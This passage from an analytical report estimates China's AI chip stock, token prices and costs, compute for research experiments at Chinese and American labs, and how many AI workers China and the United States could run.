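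Corvino's estimate is therefore weak evidence about the size of China's stock, and it doesn't show whether that stock is large enough. If four-fifths of the chips are idle at any moment, China has a lot of spare capacity in theory. A start-up may still be unable to use it, because the idle chips may belong to other companies, be too weak for a large model, or not be running yet. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million and cautioned that a single total is only partly informative.

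Corvino also calculated that if inference grew fivefold and the idle share stayed the same, China would need about 11 million H100e, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. It could not get that many chips in a year. Growth that fast would have to come from using idle chips, serving models more efficiently or using smaller models.

### Prices per million tokens

Chinese labs' prices differ from each other almost as much as they differ from American labs' prices. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) gives these prices for July 2026. Z.ai is Zhipu's international name.

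| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens | Share of Fable 5's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 | 2 per cent |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $4.40 | 9 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 | 30 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 | 100 per cent |

CAICT's October report covers more models and uses data up to August. It converts different billing methods to a single scale. On that scale, the average Chinese price in 2026 was 13.46 yuan. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan, almost nine times as much.

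Output prices can be misleading, because customers buy far more input than output. ByteDance charges 30 yuan (about $4.35) per million output tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, 6 yuan for new input and 1.2 yuan for cached input. 张 reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that the average cost in coding and agent work is only 1.96 yuan per million tokens. A mix of 89 per cent cached input, 10 per cent new input and 1 per cent output would cost almost exactly that, with output making up 15 per cent of the bill.

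The price gap between Chinese and other models is smaller in actual spending than in list prices. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models accounted for 65 per cent of tokens but 30 per cent of spending in September, so their tokens cost on average about a quarter as much as those from other models.

### Estimating the cost

An analyst can check whether a token price covers the cost of the chips by dividing a chip's hourly rent by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The example below is for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with eight input tokens for each output token.

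1. In the H100 test used earlier, a chip processed 6,540 input tokens or generated 2,790 output tokens per second. Generating 1 million output tokens takes 358 seconds, and processing 8 million input tokens takes 1,223 seconds. The total is 0.44 chip-hours.
2. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed in 2025, this costs $0.88.
3. If chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, the provider has to pay for idle hours too, and the cost rises to $1.60.
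4. If 90 per cent of the input comes from a cache and costs nothing to process, the cost falls to $0.49.

Scaling these costs by parameters per token gives rough figures for other models. Kimi K2.6's price comes from Epoch AI.

| Model | Chip cost, 90 per cent cached | Chip cost, no caching | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.64 | $2.12 | $0.87 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.42 | $1.38 | $4.00 |
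| Kimi K3 | $1.37 | $4.49 | $15 |

Providers also charge for input, so their revenue per million output tokens is higher than the last column shows. Even V4-Pro's very low price could therefore cover the rent, at least for customers whose input is mostly cached. K3's price is several times the estimated cost of its chips.

The rent is the least certain number. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour at a time when chips were cheap in China, and a shortage would have pushed rents up. At $4 an hour, every cost in the table doubles, and V4-Pro's output price no longer covers the chip rent, even with heavy caching. The estimate also leaves out research, training, staff and free users. K3 needs a large group of closely linked chips, which probably cost more per hour than ordinary H100s.

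### Why Chinese prices are low

Chinese models are priced lower than American ones partly because they are smaller. Epoch AI notes that output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as output from Kimi K2.6, and guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50 per cent while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, OpenAI's margin would account for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of 3.75 would come mainly from K2.6 being smaller. But the estimate above suggests that K2.6 may be more profitable than Epoch AI assumes.

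Size explains much less of the price difference between Chinese models. K3 costs 17 times as much as V4-Pro per output token but uses only about twice as many parameters. DeepSeek may serve V4-Pro more efficiently, but a gap that large probably also reflects what each company chose to charge.

American prices also have to cover research costs. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures AI use, told Gordon that Anthropic includes its research costs in what it charges, whereas anyone running a free Chinese model pays only for chips and energy. Companies that only host Chinese models can therefore offer them cheaply, but Moonshot and DeepSeek still have to recover their own research costs or lose money.

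Some Chinese AI developers are losing a lot of money. Gordon's April article reports that Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, or 6.5 yuan for every yuan it earned. MiniMax had an adjusted net loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million. Investors are therefore paying for much of what these companies do, which lets them keep prices low to win customers. But higher research spending drove Zhipu's loss, so these accounts don't prove that either company sells tokens below the cost of producing them.

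Free services are a clearer case of subsidy. More than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day, but it brought in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to press reports cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than 0.005 yuan per user per day, which would buy about 2,500 tokens at 1.96 yuan per million, enough for two or three short questions. ByteDance can afford this because it has other businesses.

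Slower service probably saves money too, since a chip can serve more people at lower speeds. CAICT found that Chinese models averaged 78 tokens per second in August, compared with 113 for typical foreign models. But Chinese services have sped up from an average of 38 tokens per second in 2025, so customers are not simply paying less for a worsening service.

Cheap electricity matters less than people often suggest, though Gordon lists it among the reasons for low Chinese prices. If a chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts and power costs 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour in China, the provider saves 7.5 cents an hour, less than 4 per cent of a $2 hourly rent. Abundant power also makes it easier to open new data centres, but that helps only companies that can get chips for them.

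Cheap Chinese chips could matter more. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that a company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. Ten of Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs have a combined peak speed of about 3.4 H100e, compared with 2.5 for one Nvidia B200. But the ten Huawei chips would need more power, space and engineering, and their low price doesn't help a buyer if Huawei can't make enough chips.

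Spare capacity was a good explanation for low prices in early 2025. ChinaTalk reported that many Chinese companies had bought chips to train models in 2023 and then given up, and that demand for inference was still too small to use the leftover chips. Chinese media expected this surplus to end by the middle of 2025. By 2026, shortages of computing power were holding back leading Chinese AI companies. That was the main finding of Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which describes a ten-day trip to those companies.

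### The price rises of 2026

CAICT's average token price almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 in 2026, after two years of price cuts. Daily token use nearly quadrupled between December and June. Supply must have grown for providers to serve the extra tokens, but a rise in both price and volume normally means demand grew faster. If China still had plenty of usable chips in 2026, competition should have kept prices down.

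The average may exaggerate the price change because the models changed too. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.6 and costs almost four times as much. A move to larger models would double the average price even if every old model cost the same as before.

Kimi K2.6 is a better comparison because it appears to have the same architecture as K2.5 and so should cost about the same to run. A ChinaTalk reader wrote that Moonshot raised its API prices by 58 per cent when it released K2.6. Moonshot had already run short of API capacity after K2.5, so scarcity is a plausible reason. But K2.6 was also a better model, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it.

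Besides Zhipu's increase in February, Gordon's April article reports price increases at Alibaba and Baidu. These companies may have raised prices to increase profits rather than to reduce the load on their servers. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes leading developers as moving away from price competition to earn steadier returns on their investments. But a company with many idle chips and several rivals would find it hard to raise prices and keep its customers, so the fact that several companies did so at once suggests that usable capacity had become scarce.

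The price rises don't show that export controls caused the scarcity. CAICT found that prices also rose abroad in 2026, although foreign companies could buy the best chips. In China, the delay before a model begins to answer grew from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August. It also grew abroad, reaching 2.08 seconds. CAICT attributes the longer delays to larger models, longer inputs and heavier use.

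### Ample capacity or cheap, rationed capacity

You can't tell from a low price and a large volume whether a company is turning customers away. Suppose a company can serve at most 100 million requests a day and charges 1 cent for each. It would publish the same price and volume whether customers wanted 100 million requests at that price or 150 million, but in the second case it would be 50 million short. It could raise the price until demand fell to 100 million, but it may prefer quotas if it wants to keep its reputation for low prices.

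To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs evidence of what happens to the next customer.

| Evidence | Ample capacity | Cheap but rationed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| New paying customers | Can buy at the listed price | Wait, or get a smaller quota |
| Price of the same model | Steady or falling | Rising, or held down by quotas |
| Rent for suitable chips | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Speed at busy hours | Close to the speed at quiet hours | Much lower |
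| Effect of adding chips | More idle chips | More paid use almost at once |

In 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu refused new subscribers and prices rose, so the first two signs pointed to rationing for the strongest Chinese models. The speed figures are less clear because monthly averages can hide slow service at busy hours. CAICT found that the same open-weight model could run almost twice as fast on one platform as on another, and that some outside platforms clearly outperformed the developer's own. Crowded servers at the developer would produce that pattern, although CAICT attributes it mainly to differences in engineering and cost control.

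China may well have had cheap chatbots and a shortage of inference capacity at the same time. A short chat on a small model takes very little chip time, so ByteDance could give 200 million people a nearly free chatbot while Moonshot could not sell subscriptions to programmers who wanted K3. Most of the national token count could come from services like ByteDance's even if most of the shortage were in services like Moonshot's.

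## Estimating the compute left for research experiments

AI companies use far more computing power on research experiments than on the final training runs that produce their released models. A Chinese lab that is short of chips could therefore keep enough for its final training run and its paying customers and still lose much of its ability to find better methods. The size of that loss is hard to estimate because no Chinese lab has published a full account of how it divides its chips among these uses.

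The calculation is a subtraction:

experiment compute = total compute − serving users − final training runs

The result covers everything else a lab does with its chips, including failed runs, models it never releases and text it generates for training.

### An American lab

Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in 2024, using press reports of figures the company had shown investors.

1. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion.
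2. Subtracting inference leaves $5 billion for research and development (R&D).
3. Final training runs cost about $480 million. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of this, since 65,000 H100s running for 120 days at $2 an hour, which are mid-range values, would cost about $370 million.
4. That leaves about $4.5 billion for experiments and other research, or two-thirds of the total.

These figures are uncertain because they include projections for the last few months of 2024 and probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI had spread its research cost over three years, R&D would come to $6 billion, and final runs would still be a small part of it.

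Serving users took 26 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, far below the 60 to 80 per cent that Heim and Huang called typical. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget that year on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These figures support Heim's premise that a final training run takes a small share of the chips, but they suggest that experiments used at least as many of the remaining chips as serving customers did.

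A yearly average also understates the share of chips that a final training run occupies while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably training on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. That run may have occupied between a fifth and half of the company's chips during those months.

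### A Chinese lab

Epoch AI's data on chip users cover only five American developers. The best evidence on Chinese labs comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of that spending went to final training runs. The last column is calculated from the other two.

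| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Left for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | $109 million |

OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on experiments as Zhipu and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. Zhipu's $189 million, which excludes hardware it owns, would rent about 10,800 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, that share falls to about 12 per cent.

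Zhipu probably spent much less on serving users than on R&D in 2025. Its revenue that year was 724 million yuan. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that 73.7 per cent of this came from running models on customers' own infrastructure, where the customer normally supplies the chips. The rest was about $26 million, roughly an eighth of the R&D compute bill. Serving could have cost more than R&D only if Zhipu gave away a lot of usage or sold it far below cost. Demand for its coding service surged in 2026, however, so serving has probably taken a larger share since then.

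Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while for his side "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Business Today (2026) reported that Lin saw a less than 20 per cent chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders through fundamental breakthroughs in the next three to five years, and that people at Tencent and Zhipu held similar views.

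Lin also said that American compute might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times. That is a larger gap than in most national counts, but the spending gaps between OpenAI and the two Chinese start-ups fall within the range. As the head of a research team, Lin has an interest in asking for more chips. Still, Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so customers could plausibly have taken most of its compute even if they did not at Zhipu.

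The table below uses Lin's remark to illustrate how much compute a Chinese lab might have left for experiments. The total of 100,000 H100e is a round number, not an estimate for any company, and both serving shares are guesses. The table assumes that final training runs take the same share of R&D compute as at Zhipu, or as at OpenAI in 2024.

| H100e | OpenAI, end of 2025 | Chinese lab, 80 per cent for serving | Chinese lab, 50 per cent for serving |
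|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,740,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Serving users | 870,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Final runs | 84,000 | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| Experiments | 786,000 | 17,500 | 43,800 |

OpenAI has about 17 times as many chips as this lab. It has 18 times as much compute for experiments if the lab uses half its chips for serving, and 45 times as much if the lab uses 80 per cent.

Small changes also have a large effect on experiments at the lab that uses 80 per cent of its compute for serving. If its customers needed 10 per cent more compute and it moved 8,000 chips from experiments to serve them, its experiments would shrink by almost half. If it lost 10 per cent of all its chips and took the whole loss from experiments, they would shrink by 57 per cent.

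Some labs do take computing power from other work to give to their models. Caixin reported that Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential operations across departments during the Spring Festival in February 2026 to free computing power for AI models, which it described as giving priority to training. A holiday pause doesn't show how Alibaba divides its chips for the rest of the year. Liang Wenfeng's remark that DeepSeek's problem was the chip embargo rather than funding is even less specific, because it doesn't distinguish research from serving customers.

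### What experiments are for

Before a lab commits to a final training run, it must choose the model's design, the training data and the order of that data. Researchers first try an idea on a small model, which might take less than a thousandth of the final run's compute. If it works, they repeat the trial at several larger sizes and extend the trend to predict the result at full size. They need these *scaling tests* because a method that improves a small model may not help a large one, or may make it unstable.

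Much of the other work is inference. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and each can be thousands of tokens long. Labs also produce *synthetic data* by having a model write examples, then filtering them for quality.

A chip like the H20, which is poor at training, is still useful for research because it can generate attempts and synthetic data. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. A lab can therefore run some of its research on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for scaling tests and final runs.

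Inference-heavy research also gets less arithmetic out of each chip. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in ordinary training and less in reinforcement learning. Experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors and set up the next trial. The shares above measure spending, so they overstate the share of computation that goes to experiments.

### Why fewer trials slow discovery

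DeepSeek-V3 shows how small a final training run can be. DeepSeek put the run's cost at $5.576 million, or about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The roughly 1,814 H800s that served DeepSeek's users on an average day in February 2025 could have done it in 64 days. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen pointed out that this cost left out hundreds of earlier experiments that produced the insights behind the run.

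A lab with enough compute for the final run but not for the experiments has to train with worse methods. Suppose a lab tests 240 ideas a year, one in 20 works, and each success makes training 10 per cent more efficient. After a year it has 12 improvements, which together make training 3.1 times as efficient. A lab with half the experiment compute tests 120 ideas and finds six improvements, which together make training 1.8 times as efficient. If both then do a final run of the same size, the second lab's run has 56 per cent as much effective compute as the first's.

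This example probably overstates the loss, because a lab with fewer chips would drop its least promising ideas first. But the example also leaves out a loss the lab could face. If the lab has only enough compute for small trials, it won't discover that some ideas fail at full size until it has used its final run on them.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A lab short of chips could hire more researchers to choose and design its experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and researchers. If labs can easily replace one with the other, they will use much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one makes the other less useful. At zero, neither can replace the other.

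Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute and *σ* is the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

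Their second model measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments.

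The two results differ because compute became much cheaper while models grew even faster. The price of a unit of compute fell each year relative to wages, and labs bought far more compute per researcher, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. But the cost of an experiment close to the size of the best models rose faster than wages, and labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That is consistent with labs being unable to replace compute with more researchers.

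The difference matters a great deal to a lab that loses half its research compute. The table illustrates this, assuming that compute and researchers were initially equally important and that the size of the final run stays the same.

| Elasticity | Fall in research effort | Extra researchers needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 0 | 50 per cent | No number is enough |

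In the second model, the lab could also respond to a shortage of compute for experiments by training a smaller final model. Each near-frontier experiment would then be smaller too, so the lab could run as many as before.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no data on most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of possible near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Their staff counts include people who do no research, and they filled gaps in the wage data with figures from job advertisements and salary websites. The data include only one Chinese lab, DeepSeek, and cover it for just two years.

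Better data would have to come from the labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) lists the shares of R&D spending that go to staff, data, experiments and inference among the most useful figures AI companies could publish.

### Moonshot's release interval

The most direct evidence that chip controls can slow development is a forecast by Moonshot. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the loss of all its overseas computing to at least double the usual six months between its major releases. If each release takes a fixed amount of R&D compute, a doubled interval means that Moonshot expects to lose about half of that compute. But the next model, K4, may need more compute. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that K4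 would be much larger than K3 and that Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's newest chips. A larger model would take longer even if Moonshot kept all its current chips.

The forecast describes a complete loss of access, which the November rule on overseas data centres might not cause. A company that expects new restrictions to hurt it may also exaggerate the damage when talking to customers, investors or officials. Moonshot has not published how it divides its overseas chips between experiments and final runs.

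Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is harder to reconcile with Heim's argument. Zhipu had planned to release it in November 2026. One person told The Business Times that Zhipu had later hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but that the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, a chip shortage would be delaying a final training run, the kind of work Heim argues controls affect least. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, so it may have reached the size at which Heim expected controls to affect training. The same person also blamed the possible delay on American companies' efforts to stop rivals from learning from their models' answers.

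### How followers save on experiments

Chinese labs have so far released models quickly despite having far less compute. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 early in 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Zhipu went from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 in about two months. These short intervals suggest that any shortage of experiments has not been crippling.

However, release dates are a weak measure of research speed, because a lab can release a modest improvement to an old model under a new number. GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in November 2026 while GLM-5.5 was late, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a lab can still make large gains without a new flagship training run, though it needs experiments to find them.

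A lab that follows others can also skip experiments whose results it already knows. American companies and universities publish some of their methods, researchers exchange rumours, and a successful product shows that an approach works even if its maker doesn't explain how. One speaker in the ChinaTalk translation was confident that Chinese labs could reproduce a proven method within months, but said it was much harder to explore problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

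If followers do save on experiments, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one video model.

*Distillation*, training a model on another model's answers, can save even more. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 13 million exchanges.

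The answers save compute mainly because they reflect experiments that the American lab has already paid for. Writing the answers takes comparatively little compute. If each of those 13 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, an H100 running DeepSeek's model could generate them all in about 13,000 hours, for about $26,000. Even if Claude needed 20 times as much compute per token, the cost would be less than half a per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute bill.

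A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

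If distillation has been hiding a shortage of experiments, progress at Chinese labs should slow as American companies get better at blocking distillation. The delay to GLM-5.5 is an early sign. But the tighter rule on overseas chips took effect in the same month, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the rule and how much from the blocking.

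## Estimating how many AI workers a country can run

China's chips could do about as much work each day as 18 million people, and America's could do about five times as much. Both estimates use a conversion rate that Epoch AI worked out for OpenAI in October 2025, and they cover only tasks that AI can already do. The 18 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio between the two countries is more reliable, because most of the errors affect both estimates equally.

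### Why the number might matter

In the essay that RAND republished, Heim treats AI systems as virtual employees. He lists drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research as fields where America could employ more of them than China, and he expects the extra output to compound. He adds that a country short of compute can sell fewer AI services abroad.

Epoch AI describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI can fully replace human workers. The workforce could then grow many times faster than it does now, and so could the economy, because a country can double its stock of AI chips in a year but not its population.

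The effect might appear first in AI research. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and many of them aren't researchers. A few million AI workers who were good at research would far outnumber those employees and could speed up work on the next model. A country that could run more AI workers would then also have an advantage in developing new models.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that compute determines how widely a state can deploy AI for national security. It says that China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that AI could replace the human enforcers that repressive governments have always depended on. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the tighter controls it recommends.

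### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI began by estimating how many tokens OpenAI's chips process in a day.

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, for inference. Assuming they ran at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, they did about 10²⁵ operations a day.
2. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. That gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
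3. Usage data gave a similar answer. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion.
4. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

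The other estimate uses METR's tests of AI models on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. On that basis, OpenAI could run 2.4 million to 24 million AI workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million AI workers and a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how much human thought a token corresponds to. If human thought is measured in tokens, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it may use far more on other jobs.

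Using software tasks to estimate the number of AI workers can also mislead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model able to complete eight-hour test tasks can't necessarily do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. METR compares such a model to a new hire who doesn't know the company, and notes that real jobs are messier than its tests.

Some earlier estimates divided total computing power by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. That figure assumes each worker works around the clock. Assuming eight-hour days instead raises it to about 350,000.

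OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same method would give 28 million workers in October 2026 if nothing else changed.

### Newer estimates and current token use

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on a personal website, estimates that the world could run about 6.8 million AI workers, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone. It assumes that companies use 60 per cent of the world's AI chips for inference and that a server with eight H200s averages 1,500 tokens per second. Each worker writes 100 tokens per second, so a server supports 15.

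Much of the difference comes from working hours. These AI workers work a 40-hour week, whereas Epoch AI counts all the work that chips do in 24 hours. If the servers ran three shifts a day, they could do the work of about 20 million people.

A third method uses prices. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, calculates from METR's tests that about $80 of AI use does 13 hours of human work, or about $6 per hour. Renting an H100 costs roughly twice that per hour, so one H100 does about two hours of expert work every hour, or six eight-hour workdays per day. The prices include the AI company's profit, so the true number could be higher.

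Agents now use many more tokens than Epoch AI assumed. In a test of AI research skills cited by caseymilkweed, agents averaged 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is about 24 million per person per day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens would support only about 800,000 workers. That estimate is probably too low, because much of an agent's input is cached.

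High token use doesn't always mean that much work is getting done. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Meta employees competed on an internal ranking by having agents do hours of research just to use up tokens. The heaviest user consumed about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, roughly 400 times the average.

### China and the United States

To illustrate, the next table applies these conversion rates to both countries. It uses 2.8 million H100e for China, which is the amount its developers can use, and 14.4 million for the United States, which is 72 per cent of a world total of 20 million. The table assumes that both countries use 44 per cent of their chips for inference, as OpenAI did.

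| Method | Eight-hour days of work per H100e per day | Workers in China | Workers in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.7 | 0.9 million | 5 million |
| Servers in three shifts | 5.6 | 7 million | 36 million |
| Prices | 6 | 7 million | 38 million |
| Epoch AI's median | 15 | 18 million | 92 million |

Across Epoch AI's range, China would have between 1 million and 770 million AI workers. The median is equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

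Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive China's 18 million is.

| Change | Workers in China |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent of chips used for inference | 33 million |
| 20 per cent of chips used for inference | 8 million |
| A model with twice as many parameters per token | 9 million |
| Inputs of 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000 | 5 million |
| Half of all attempts fail | 9 million |
| The last three changes together | 1.4 million |

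The figure for longer inputs assumes that China's output would fall by the same proportion as Epoch AI's estimate of world output. Caching would reduce the loss. The figure for failed attempts assumes that someone can easily tell which ones succeeded. If a person has to check every result, a shortage of checkers may limit output before a shortage of chips does.

The number of AI workers a country can run also depends on how fast each one must work. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculates that 1,000 of a hypothetical future chip could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The faster setting cuts total output by 93 per cent. A country that needed quick responses, for example to stop a cyberattack, could therefore run far fewer agents than these tables indicate.

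### Why the ratio is firmer

All these estimates follow the same formula:

workers = chips × share used for inference × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per day's work

Nobody has a good estimate of how many tokens a day's work takes, but this doesn't affect the ratio between two countries' totals if both run models of similar quality. If a day's work takes ten times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed, both countries have a tenth as many AI workers, and America still has five times as many as China.

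The ratio of American to Chinese AI workers still depends on how many chips each country has. If China lost all its foreign rentals and had only 1.8 million H100e, America would have eight times as many workers as China. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if the government tightened the controls. Heim's tenfold figure is therefore closer to what tighter controls might achieve than to America's lead in early 2026.

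The ratio also depends on how each country uses its chips. If China used 80 per cent of its chips for inference while America used 44 per cent, America's lead would shrink to a factor of 2.8. If instead Chinese models needed twice as many tokens for the same job, the lead would grow to a factor of about 10. A range of 3 to 10 is still much narrower than Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, whose upper end is 750 times its lower end.

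### Jobs that a weaker model can't do

A weaker model often needs more tokens for the same job, as Kimi K2 did on coding problems. On harder jobs, extra tokens may not help.

METR (2026) tested this by asking six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already spent many months optimising. METR estimated from interviews that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster. It then looked for each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person starts to achieve more than the model for the same money.

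GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR retested their final versions and found them no faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder reports that each run could cost up to $10,000 and that the longest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Developers have since released stronger models, which might do better.

METR suggests that agents stop finding improvements once they have found all the ones they can. If so, a second copy of an agent would mostly find what the first one found, and a million copies would be worth much less than a million researchers. Cunningham (2026) argues more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either can do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

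If Cunningham is right, a single national total is misleading because the gap between the two countries depends on the task. America has about five times as many AI workers as China for tasks that both countries' models can do. But if only the best American models can do a task, China has no workers for it until its own models catch up, however many chips it has. For those tasks, being a few months behind could matter more than having fewer chips.

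AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. In most of METR's runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost. METR thinks its agents ran too many experiments, but Dean also expects experiments to need more compute than the AI researchers. In his forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. A country could therefore run more AI researchers than it could provide with compute for experiments.

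### Demand, organisation and priorities

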